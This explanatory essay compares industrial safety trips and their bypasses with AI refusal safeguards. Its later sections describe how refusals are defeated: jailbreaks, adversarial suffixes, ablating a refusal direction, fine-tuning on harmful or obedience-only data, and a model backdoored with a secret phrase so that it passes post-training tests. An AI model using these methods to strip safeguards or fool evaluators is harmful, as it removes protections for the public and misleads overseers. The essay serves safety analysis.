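# Where the comparison between industrial safety trips and AI refusals fails

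## What a safety trip is and what a refusal is

A safety trip is an automatic action that brings an industrial plant to a safe state when a measured value, such as a pressure or a temperature, passes a limit. A refusal is the trained tendency of an AI language model to decline harmful requests. Both are meant to prevent harm that a useful system could cause, and both have drawbacks, since a trip stops production and a refusal leaves a user without an answer. Industrial plants have a long record of accidents that happened after someone switched off the trip, and people who worry about the erosion of AI safeguards cite that record as a warning. How well the warning applies to AI depends on how similar the two safeguards are.

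### One trip, from sensor to valve

Suppose gas wells on the seabed feed a platform through a pipeline that can safely hold 100 bar. If a valve at the platform closes, the gas has nowhere to go, and the wells can push the pressure to 140 bar. Something must then shut off the wells before the pipe bursts near people. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes such protection in *Safety instrumented systems for the overpressure protection of pipeline risers*, its guidance for offshore inspectors.

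In a typical arrangement, three pressure transmitters on the pipe send continuous readings to a logic solver, which compares them with the trip point, say 95 bar. When any two readings pass that limit, the logic solver cuts the signal that holds the shut-off valves open, and springs close them. Because two readings are required, one broken instrument can neither shut the wells by itself nor prevent the shutdown. Once the valves close, the system is in its safe state, in which the wells no longer feed the pipe and the pressure stops rising. HSE recommends spring-return valves because they also close if electric or hydraulic power is lost. The shutdown doesn't need an operator, but reopening the valves normally does, because HSE advises in *Control systems* that a trip should not reset itself without good justification.

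The sensors, logic solver and valves together make up a safety instrumented system (SIS). Engineers call the valves "final elements" because they do the physical work. According to HSE, the actuators that move the valves are often the least reliable part of the system. IEC 61511 is the main standard for these systems in chemicals, refining, and oil and gas, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) adopts its 2003 edition unchanged.

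A safety trip may go years without being needed, and during that time an open valve that has seized looks the same as one that would close. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* distinguishes safe failures, which can shut a plant down unnecessarily, from dangerous failures, which may keep the trip from acting and can stay hidden. Engineers look for hidden dangerous failures with a proof test, a periodic trial of the safeguard. They rate the trip by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not act when the plant needs it.

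Safety integrity levels (SILs) are bands of these probabilities, each a factor of ten wide. A SIL 1 trip fails on between one in 100 and one in 10 demands, a SIL 2 trip on between one in 1,000 and one in 100, and so on up to SIL 4. For pipelines, HSE doubts that anyone can assure more than SIL 3 in practice.

### Why the trip stands apart from ordinary control

A plant also has an ordinary control system, which continuously adjusts flows, pressures and temperatures. HSE notes in *Functional safety* that its designers normally aim for flexible operation and maximum production rather than accident prevention. Accidents often result from its failure.

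When one valve serves both control and protection, a single fault can create an emergency and remove the defence against it. If the valve jams open, the control system can no longer hold the pressure down, and the trip sends its closing signal to the same jammed valve. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two or more safeguards together. Under IEC 61511, unless the control system itself meets the standard, designers must keep it independent enough that it cannot compromise the trip. They must also limit the risk reduction they claim for it as a safeguard to less than a factor of ten.

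Separation is a matter of degree, though. HSE points out that a pipeline's backup trip uses the same technology as its first trip, so the two will always share some ways of failing.

Some trips are hardwired circuits that nobody can reprogram, but many modern ones run on programmable controllers, industrial computers whose logic an engineer can rewrite. Wolters Kluwer's *Functional Safety* (2017), a post based on a paper by Mirek Generowicz, traces the change from the simple pneumatic, hydraulic or hardwired electrical circuits that plants used after the Second World War to the programmable systems that entered safety functions in the 1970s. Engineers could predict completely how the old circuits would behave under a fault, whereas programmable systems can have hidden faults and do not automatically fall into a safe state.

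HSE still prefers the older, non-programmable kind of logic solver for the basic function of the pipeline trip, although it accepts a programmable one at SIL 3 if the software methods are mature and have extensive evidence from the field. Software also makes deliberate interference with the safety system a concern, which it hardly was with relay panels. The second edition of IEC 61511, which IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) combines with a later amendment, added a requirement to assess such security risks.

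### What a bypass is, and why plants need it

A bypass is a deliberate act that stops a safeguard from working while the system it protects keeps running. Chevron's *DS&C Bypassing Critical Protections Standard* covers blocking, isolating, overriding and disconnecting a device, among other methods, "so that it will not perform its designed function". On a relay panel, this may mean clipping a short wire, called a jumper, across two terminals. On a programmable system, an engineer may do it from a screen. *Best Practices for Temporary Interlock Bypass* (2018) applies to both hard-wired and software safeguards.

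Plants have ordinary reasons to bypass a trip. A pump may have a trip that stops it when the flow is too low, but there is no flow at start-up, so the trip would stop the pump before it had moved anything. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), gives this low-flow safeguard as an example of a start-up bypass, alongside bypasses for repair and scheduled testing. Likewise, a technician who tests a trip by feeding a false high pressure into a transmitter would shut down the plant every time unless something held back the final action. IEC 61511 therefore calls for designers to plan for tests on a running plant, and gives the example of a bypass facility with an alarm that sounds while the bypass is on.

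HSE is stricter about the pipeline trip and wants its basic function to have no inhibit facility. Start-up may require small bypass valves to even out the pressure on either side of the main valves. HSE wants interlocks on these bypass valves so that opening them cannot remove the protection.

A bypass is a normal tool in a well-run plant. Its safety depends on permission, a record, a short duration, and a compensating measure, which is a temporary protection that replaces the safeguard. A jumper wire installed under these conditions is physically the same as one left in place for two years without a record.

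### One harmful request, through a hosted model

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that are set during training and used to turn an input text into an output. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has about 70 billion of them. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone who accepts the licence can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface without ever receiving the weights.

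Suppose a user asks a hosted model how to make a nerve agent. The first safeguard is the model's own refusal. Before release, the developer trained the model on harmful requests and rewarded replies that declined them, which shifted its weights until declining became the likely response. The model composes a refusal one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by the same process it uses for any other reply, and has no separate refusal unit. For each token, it computes a set of probabilities, and the software usually picks from them partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and something else on the next.

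Classifiers are components separate from the model that screen its inputs, outputs or internal activity and can block them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. While the model writes, a classifier that needs very little computing power reads its internal activity and scores the exchange. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a separate language model with another reading of the internal activity to judge the reply in light of the request. Only this second stage can refuse. The first can therefore be highly sensitive, because a false alarm there uses some computing time but the user never notices it.

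Account monitoring is slower and tracks the customer rather than a single message. A provider can keep records of flagged requests, search them for patterns across many conversations, and warn or suspend an account. The user may already have received an answer by then, but loses the chance to keep trying.

A user whose request is refused may try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In a simple case, the user frames the request as a scene for a novel, and the model includes in the story what it would have refused to say directly. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work across many harmful requests, because a user who finds one does not need a new strategy for each request.

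Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's weights. Most of it is harmless, such as when a law firm fine-tunes a model on its own contracts so that new drafts follow its house style. But the model's refusals are also encoded in those weights, so further training can weaken them, as it can any other learned behavior.

### The comparison at its strongest

The case for comparing the two fields is based on a pattern of human behaviour, so it does not require a refusal to resemble a valve. Someone weakens a safeguard because it gets in the way, and nothing goes wrong for a while. People come to treat the weakened safeguard as normal and use it as the starting point for their next decision.

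AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018) notes that an industrial bypass may lead to no event at all, which can give staff a false sense of security. People then come to treat a departure from the rules as ordinary because it has not hurt anyone yet, a process called normalization of deviation.

If the pressure in a pipeline reaches the trip point once in ten years on average, a month-long bypass has less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of coinciding with that event. Nearly everyone who tries it therefore sees no harm and wrongly concludes that bypassing the trip is safe. Across many plants and years, some bypasses do coincide with such an event, and Generowicz, writing for Wolters Kluwer, lists bypasses and overrides among the causes of many disasters.

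AI developers face the same kind of pressure. Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, about one request in 260. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this limited how practical the system was to deploy. A provider could respond by raising the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request, or by exempting an important customer. Costs and complaints would fall immediately, and because very few users want a nerve agent, months might pass without visible harm.

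A provider could also conclude less from hearing of no harm than a plant operator could. An operator generally hears about an explosion on its own site, but a provider may never learn what somebody did with an answer.

The Anthropic figures are evidence of pressure to weaken safeguards, but not that the safeguards were weakened. The team responded by building a classifier system that used less compute, refused only 0.05% of traffic, and resisted attack better than the old system in the team's tests. In both AI and refineries, a safeguard that gets in the way can also prompt engineers to improve it.

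Four claimed differences stand against the comparison:

1. A refusal is trained in, whereas a trip is wired. An engineer can point to the trip, test it apart from the rest of the plant and replace it. The refusal shares its weights with everything else the model does. Classifiers fit this claim badly, since they are separate components, and so do trips that run on software.

2. Attackers defeat AI safeguards from outside, while a plant's own staff bypass trips from inside. The technician with the jumper has a job to finish and usually wants the plant to survive. The author of a jailbreak wants the safeguard to fail, and can try again with new wording for as long as the account stays open.

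3. AI safeguards are probabilistic. A healthy trip closes the valve every time the pressure passes the limit, and a model may refuse a request on Monday and answer it on Tuesday. Engineers do put a probability on every trip as well, so the claim has to be about where the uncertainty comes from and whether anyone can measure it.

4. Fine-tuning can remove a refusal. Whoever holds the weights can train the refusal away and pass the altered copy on to others, after which the original developer has nothing left to switch back on. A bypassed trip is still bolted to the pipe, and someone can put it back into service the same afternoon.

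## Where refusal sits inside a model

An engineer who doubts that a safety trip will work can remove its shut-off valve, test it on a bench and reinstall it. To test refusal this way, someone would first have to find the part of the model that produces it. Several research groups have looked for that part since 2024. They found refusal easy to switch off in most of the models they studied, but nobody has managed to separate it from the rest of the model.

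### What a direction is

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For every token, it passes a list of numbers called activations from layer to layer, and each layer adds to these numbers. The list has 1,536 numbers in the Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and 5,120 in the 14-billion version. Researchers usually look for meaning in combinations of these numbers rather than in single ones.

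Two numbers give a position on a map, and 1,536 numbers give a position in a space with 1,536 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed combination of those dimensions, just as northeast is a combination of north and east.

Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged 4 and 5 on harmful requests and 1 and 1 on harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless averages from the harmful ones gives 3 and 4, the direction from harmless requests towards harmful ones. Scaled to a length of one, this direction is 0.6 and 0.8. To score a request, a researcher multiplies its first activation by 0.6 and its second by 0.8, and adds the results. The average harmful request scores 6.4, compared with 1.4 for the average harmless one.

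Harmful requests could score high on the direction even if it doesn't cause refusal, just as a gauge needle moves with the pressure without causing it. Researchers therefore intervene while the model runs. In one test, they remove the direction's component from the activations, so that every request scores zero, and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. In another, they add the direction during harmless requests and check whether the model starts to refuse them. If refusals stop in the first test and appear in the second, the direction has a causal role.

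### One direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, and found one direction in each model that passed. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests, but largely stopped refusing when the team suppressed this direction. When the team added the direction to a Gemma model, it declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

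Suppressing refusal barely changed other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 79.9% to 79.8%, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems went from 91.2% to 90.8%. Scores dropped consistently only on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Many of its questions concern misinformation and conspiracies, which are close to topics that models refuse.

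Llama 2 comes with a default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each conversation, which includes safety guidelines. In the same experiments, the 70-billion-parameter version with refusal suppressed complied with 62.9% of harmful test requests without this prompt, but only 4.4% with it. The written instructions restored most of the refusals, so the suppressed direction cannot have been the model's only route to refusing.

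In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation procedure, rather than a comparison of averages, to search for further directions that controlled refusal with few side effects. They found cones of such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone is the set of all mixtures of a few basic directions in any non-negative proportions. Every model they tested had cones with up to five basic directions, although more of the mixtures worked poorly as the number of basic directions rose.

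Several directions could still act on the same mechanism. Even directions at right angles may not be independent, because later layers mix what earlier layers kept apart. When Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed one direction, a second at right angles to it also weakened in later layers. They then looked for directions that did not affect each other in any layer, and found several. In a small Gemma model, each additional direction they suppressed removed more refusals, and suppressing four or more together outperformed the 2024 method, which used a single direction. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but the team had optimised every direction towards the same target answers and could not rule out other mechanisms that the search had missed.

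Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues studied three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and derived 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime, to give professional advice or to answer an incomplete question. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. They emphasise how different the directions are, but two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would score close to 0, so these also have a good deal in common.

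Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful test prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones, whichever of the 11 directions the team added. The refusals differed mainly in wording. One direction produced replies about the model not being human, and another produced warnings about illegality.

Suppression gave different results. On a test pool that mixed all kinds of refusal, suppressing any single category's direction removed at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals, but suppressing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 81.1%. The mixed direction removed 87.1% in Qwen and 69.5% in Llama. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with additional features for particular topics and styles. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) also separates the form of a refusal from the decision to refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, suppressing one group of features late in the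 network changed replies such as "I cannot provide instructions" into impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous.

At least one model does not fit the 2024 result. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Suppressing the most obvious candidate direction turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers. Suppressing another removed 88% of them, but only because the model's output became incoherent. Refusal in this model seems to be spread across many components, which makes it harder to switch off with one intervention but also means an inspector can't check it in a single place.

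### Which weights carry refusal

Activations last only while the model processes a text, but the weights that produce them are permanent. In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026), Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari studied which weights are responsible for refusal. They used two pairs of models, each with one safety-trained model and one of identical design without that training. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and counted how many harmful requests the resulting hybrid refused.

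Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers for each token separately. The team's larger test, on one of the pairs, used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. Copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, compared with 8 from copying all the attention weights. MLPs hold most of the weights in models of this kind, which may explain part of the gap.

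The team then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and searched for the best block to copy first. They ran six searches, one for each combination of model pair and set of harmful prompts, and layers 8 to 11 came first every time. This is weak evidence that refusal is located in those layers, because the margins were thin. In one search, this block tied with four others at 3 refusals out of 30. In another, no single block produced any refusals, and the team broke the tie by counting other safe answers.

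Even in the test with 100 prompts, layers 8 to 11 alone produced only 13 refusals. The total rose to 64 when the team copied six of the seven blocks, then fell to 61 with all seven. If refusal were made of separate parts, adding the last block should not have reduced it. The full MLP transplant also made the hybrid refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts chosen to reveal excessive refusal. The experiments therefore found a region where refusal is more concentrated, but not a separable component, in two pairs of fairly small models.

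### From recognising harm to refusing

A trip uses one component to measure pressure and another to determine the response. Some evidence suggests a similar division inside models. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues as showing that a model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply, because recognising harm and refusing are separable mechanisms.

The harmfulness and refusal directions are still closely related. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) measured a similarity of 0.69 to 0.86 between them in five models. Arditi and colleagues had already cautioned that their "refusal direction" might actually represent harm or danger.

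Ordinary use can separate a model's recognition of a harmful request from its refusal. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues gave eight open-weight models, with 8 to 70 billion weights, the same harmful requests in two formats. The models could only reply in conversation in one format, while in the other they could use tools, which are functions that let a model act, for example by modifying a file or querying a database.

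All eight models refused less often with tools than in conversation, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation and 9.6% with tools. Showing a model the tools but telling it to reply in prose accounted for 23% to 88% of the drop, depending on the model and the wording of the system prompt.

The models still had the information that a request was harmful. A harm direction derived from conversations still separated harmful tool requests from harmless ones, scoring the harmful request higher in 76% to 91% of pairs, depending on the model. But at the same harm score, the models were less likely to refuse when tools were present. Rodríguez and colleagues estimated the score at which each model refuses half the time, and it was higher with tools in every model. On the pipeline, this would be like the trip point rising from 95 to 120 bar because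 someone had connected a new pump, while the transmitters still read correctly.

The seven models other than GPT-OSS also used partly different neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs, to represent harm in the two formats. Some of the behavioural gap may come from the measurement, since the team used a language model to judge the conversations but checked for actual tool calls in the other format. They also switched off extended reasoning where they could, so models that reason at length before acting may behave differently.

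### Safety and general ability

If refusal had its own region of the model, a developer could protect that region and train the rest. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights.

The team first subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which had been trained to be helpful and safe, to see what that training changed. They identified the directions of greatest change, which earlier researchers had proposed as a "safety subspace". They then trained the aligned models further, on mathematics problems in one case and on harmful examples in the other. About the same share of the changes from each kind of training fell within the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, the harmful training should have altered it more than the mathematics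 training did.

Changes inside the subspace had stronger effects than changes elsewhere, but they strengthened both kinds of learning. In Llama 2 7B, the team kept only the part of each change that lay in the top half of these directions, and compared the result with a random half. Mathematics accuracy was 26% with the top half and 25% with the random half. Harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.61 with the top half and 2.09 with the random half. The team interpreted the overall pattern as evidence that these directions support learning in general. But in this model the effect on harmfulness was clearly larger, so the subspace may have had some special relevance to safety there.

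A second test came closer to what a developer would want. The team trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then filtered out the changes that lay in the supposed safety subspace. Harmfulness fell, but mathematical ability also fell, and faster than when they filtered out random directions. They found no way to remove the harmful part of the training and keep the useful part.

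To study activations, the team ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and measured how far the main directions of activity overlapped between the sets. In some cases, a harmful set overlapped more with the mathematics prompts than with the other harmful set. If harmful prompts had a region of their own, the two harmful sets should have overlapped most with each other.

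Ponkshe and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Arditi and colleagues, who removed refusal with almost no loss of ability, but the two teams measured different things. Arditi and colleagues looked for one direction that controls one behaviour, just before the model begins its reply. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the broad sets of directions that account for most of the activity, at the last token the model had generated. Two sets of activations can vary along mostly the same directions and still have different averages, so heavy overlap in those directions doesn't rule out a difference between the averages.

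The findings conflict only if we take literally Ponkshe and colleagues' broader conclusion that safe and harmful behaviour have no clean linear separation. In the tool experiments, a single direction did separate harmful from harmless requests fairly well. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the directions most important to a model's learning and activity are not specific to safety. This claim is compatible with a small mechanism that can switch refusal off.

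### A controller that checks itself

The pipeline trip can shut off the wells whatever the ordinary control system is doing. A refusing model has no such separate system. It uses the same weights to interpret the request, decide whether to decline it and write the reply, so an input that misleads the model can also disable the check.

Arditi and colleagues observed this in a small Qwen model. They added a string of text, found by automated search, to the end of harmful requests. The refusal direction's score dropped to about the level of harmless requests, because the attention components that normally produced it had shifted from the request to the added string. They studied only one string in one model. But Wollschläger and colleagues also produced strings that weakened one of their independent directions, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This is a common-cause failure like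 the jammed valve, but here the user can cause it.

IEC 61511 limits how much risk reduction operators can claim for protection built into the ordinary control system. For the same reason, a developer should be cautious about how much protection to claim for refusal alone, even after good test results.

Removing refusal is also much easier than protecting it, because removal takes only one intervention that works, while protection requires knowing everything refusal depends on. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of removing it from a 70-billion-weight model at under $5. Ponkshe and colleagues cite two earlier studies that located weights critical to safety and froze them during further training, which was not enough to keep the models safe. A plant can padlock the cabinet that houses the logic solver without affecting production, but a developer who locked every weight involved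 in refusal would probably also stop the model from learning much else.

Inspection is harder for a related reason. A technician can read the trip point from the logic solver and check it with a false pressure signal. A model has no such setting to read, so Rodríguez and colleagues had to estimate its refusal threshold from hundreds of responses, and the threshold shifted when they added tools. In conversation, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B looked equally safe, with refusal rates of 94.1% and 93.5%. With tools, the rates were 9.6% and 78.0%, a difference that testing only conversations would have missed.

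Self-checking has the advantage that a refusal can draw on everything the model understands about a request, including its context and likely purpose, whereas a pressure trip only compares a number with a limit. An external monitor can also use some of that understanding, because the model's internal signal that a request is harmful often stays readable when the model fails to refuse. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier system reads internal activity this way. But the signal still comes from the model's own weights, which anyone who can retrain the model can change.

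## How fine-tuning removes refusals

For each training example, fine-tuning software calculates how likely the model was to write the desired answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. When a law firm trains a model on its contracts, the software only makes the wording of good contracts more likely. It doesn't check whether the model still refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Refusal depends on the same weights, so the adjustments can weaken it without anyone noticing.

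A customer who fine-tunes a model may damage its refusals by accident. A malicious customer may remove them on purpose through a provider's fine-tuning service, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them on their own machine. The training may look much the same in all three cases, but the people who can detect and reverse the damage differ.

### Losing refusals by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were the first to state the problem clearly. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after training, they sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and used GPT-4 to score how harmful the replies were from 1 to 5.

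With one of these collections, the share of replies that received a 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a customer who tested the model with a few requests about weapons could miss most of the change.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in newer models. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on only 100 harmless examples, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones, which counted only the most harmful replies. Guo's team also allowed larger weight changes at each step than Qi's team did by default, and Qi's team had already linked larger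 changes to greater damage.

Additional safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues trained one version of each model on 256 examples of refusals and another on about 10,000, until none gave an unsafe answer on the test. After fine-tuning on the same 100 harmless examples, the two Llama versions answered 85.7% and 59.6% of the harmful requests unsafely, and the two Qwen versions 72.4% and 67.5%. A perfect refusal score before fine-tuning therefore poorly predicts the score afterwards.

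Other abilities declined too, though less. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and Qwen's fell from 74.3% to 69.7%. A customer would probably notice a drop like Llama's but could easily overlook one like Qwen's.

Earlier researchers had blamed the loss of refusals on a minority of training examples whose adjustments to the weights conflict with refusal. Guo and colleagues tested this by using two methods to select the 100 harmless examples with the least conflict for fine-tuning. Every version of Llama still answered more than half of the harmful requests unsafely. Selecting examples this way reduced the damage in most cases, but the finished model still needed testing.

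One explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm intact and disrupts the last stage, which turns that recognition into a refusal. In a test of this, copying final-layer activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the conversion into words comes after the final layer, so copying those activations would restore the original answer no matter where in the model the damage had occurred.

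The repair experiments are more convincing. Ten examples of refusals were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting the reply with an apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with the most safety training, without changing its weights. Ten examples could hardly teach a model which requests are harmful, so it must have kept most of that knowledge. The tool experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues support this, since the signal for harm stayed readable when refusals dropped. However, Guo and colleagues studied only models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and much larger ones may behave differently.

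The customer can detect accidental damage to the model's refusals by sending it harmful requests before and after training, and can reverse the damage by adding refusals to the training data or going back to the original model. On a hosted service, the provider can do the same. But they may not think to check, because the model still drafts good contracts.

Accidental damage to refusals during fine-tuning resembles new pipework that leaves a pressure sensor behind a closed valve. The engineers wanted to change the flow and unintentionally disabled the trip without touching it, whereas a bypass is deliberate.

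### Protecting refusal during training

One precaution is to change less of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Llama gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of harmful requests after LoRA training on 100 harmless examples, and to 44.8% after training on 5,000. Qwen's rate rose less, from 4.5% to 9.1%.

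A provider can also mix examples of refusals into a customer's data. When Qi and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of replies rated most harmful fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect refusal more directly. They begin by finding the cone of refusal directions in the original model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did. Then they freeze the model's weights and train small add-on modules that edit its activations. The training minimises the sum of two quantities:

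total loss = task loss + λ × (size of the edit along the refusal directions)²

The task loss measures how badly the model does the customer's task, and λ sets how strongly the training protects refusal. Suppose an edit moves the activations 3 units along a refusal direction and 4 units at right angles to it. The penalty is λ × 3² = 9λ, and the 4 units add nothing to it. The model can therefore learn freely in every direction except the ones that refusal depends on.

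Asif and Amiri compared RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA on five models with 2 to 14 billion weights. After LoRA training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 34% to 39% of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark. With RefusalGuard, it complied with 3.5% to 5%, and its accuracy in mathematics was 79.3%, compared with 81.0% with LoRA. The results on medical questions were similar.

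They also trained the models on ten harmful examples as a stress test. Llama then complied with 69% to 75% of harmful requests under LoRA, but with no more than 2% under RefusalGuard. The drawback was greater in this test, with accuracy in mathematics at 67% instead of 76%.

In the stress test, Llama with RefusalGuard refused 99.2% of harmful requests on one benchmark, yet 21% of its responses received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. A refusal should not be among the most harmful responses, so either the ratings or the refusal count may be unreliable. The method needs independent replication before a provider relies on it.

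RefusalGuard also protects refusals only when the trainer uses it. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, and Asif and Amiri report no test against a trainer who leaves the protection out. It can help an honest customer or a provider who controls the training, but it can't stop someone who has the weights from training without it.

### Deliberate removal through a provider's service

Some providers let customers upload training examples for a hosted model, then train a private copy and give the customers access to it. A customer can use this service to try to remove the model's refusals, and the training runs on the provider's own computers.

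In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples for less than $0.20. The share of its replies with the highest harmfulness score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. As far as they could tell, OpenAI's screening did not flag anything.

Better screening would have caught that attack. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17% of the requests in a larger set of 100 harmful examples, but GPT-4, with instructions from Qi's team, flagged all 100. The team then wrote ten examples that encouraged obedience but contained nothing harmful. None of the screening tools, including GPT-4, flagged them, yet fine-tuning on them still raised the rate of highly harmful replies to 87.3%. No check on individual examples can reliably stop such an attack, because the harm comes from the examples' combined effect on the weights.

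The provider can also test the model after training. Qi and colleagues showed how an attacker might defeat this check by fine-tuning a model to behave well unless a request contained a secret phrase. Their model gave highly harmful replies to 4.2% of test requests without the phrase and to 63.3% of the same requests with it. A proof test on a trip can also miss a fault if it doesn't reproduce real conditions, but a mechanical fault such as a seized valve doesn't disappear during an inspection.

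These results show what was possible with one service in 2023. Qi's team informed OpenAI before publication and noted that new protections might follow, so the figures are weak evidence of what current services would let through.

Training a model on harmful data about one subject can also make its answers on unrelated subjects more harmful. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma 3 4B, a model that handles both images and text, on pictures of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. They then asked it about unrelated subjects and used another model to score the worst of three replies from 0 to 100 for misalignment, a broad measure of harmful behaviour. The score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on questions with images. On text-only questions, the trained model scored 41.2.

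The study used harmful training data and measured misalignment rather than refusal, but it does show that the choice of test matters. When the team trained far fewer additional weights, the text score was only 1.2, which looks safe, while the image score was 39.1. The paper also reports 39.1 for a different experiment, in which only 10% of the training data was harmful, so one of the two figures may be an error. But the gap between images and text appeared at every training size, so a provider that tested only with text would have underestimated the damage.

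Repair was also harder than in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Further training on about 2,000 safe examples from another subject lowered the image score from 70.7 to 40.8. The two studies used different models and measures, but harmful training may leave damage that a few good examples don't undo.

A provider that finds an altered model on its own service can still stop anyone from using it by deleting that copy. It also has the original weights and knows which account uploaded the data. Until it deletes the copy, it can screen the model's replies with separate classifiers, which the customer's training doesn't change.

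### An altered model and a jumper wire

When someone fine-tunes downloaded weights on a private machine, nobody else screens the data or tests the result. In Qi and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on ten harmful examples raised its rate of highly harmful replies from 0.3% to 50%, and 100 examples raised it to 80%. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that users of open-weight models can disable monitoring and intervention as well as refusal.

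A jumper wire disables one trip at one plant. An inspector who opens the cabinet can see it, and once a technician removes it, the trip works as it did before. The plant's owner has a strong reason to have the wire removed, because the people most at risk from an explosion are usually on the site.

Anyone who alters an open-weight model can post it online, and every download is another complete working copy. The original developer can take down its own release, but no one can roll back every copy once the weights are public, a point that *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

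Trips that run on software narrow this difference a little, since an engineer can copy faulty logic to several plants. But a company that discovers the fault can identify those plants and send someone to each one, whereas nobody has a list of the computers that hold a particular set of weights.

The change is also harder to detect. An inspector can compare the model's weights before and after fine-tuning, but the law firm's harmless fine-tuning changes the weights too. The inspector therefore has to test the model with harmful requests, and may still miss a secret phrase that unlocks harmful answers. Internal measurements might help eventually. Asif and Amiri fine-tuned a Llama model and tracked how closely its activations on harmful requests matched the original refusal directions. The match fell from 0.91 to 0.63 as compliance rose from 7% to 41%. This check requires the weights of both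 versions, which an outsider rarely has when someone runs the altered model in private.

Refusals are technically easy to restore, at least after harmless training, but someone who removed them from a downloaded model did so on purpose and has no reason to restore them. The comparison with a jumper therefore works reasonably well for a model on a provider's service, where the owner can find and undo the change, but fails for downloaded weights, because the developer has permanently lost control of the safeguard.

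### Training that resists removal

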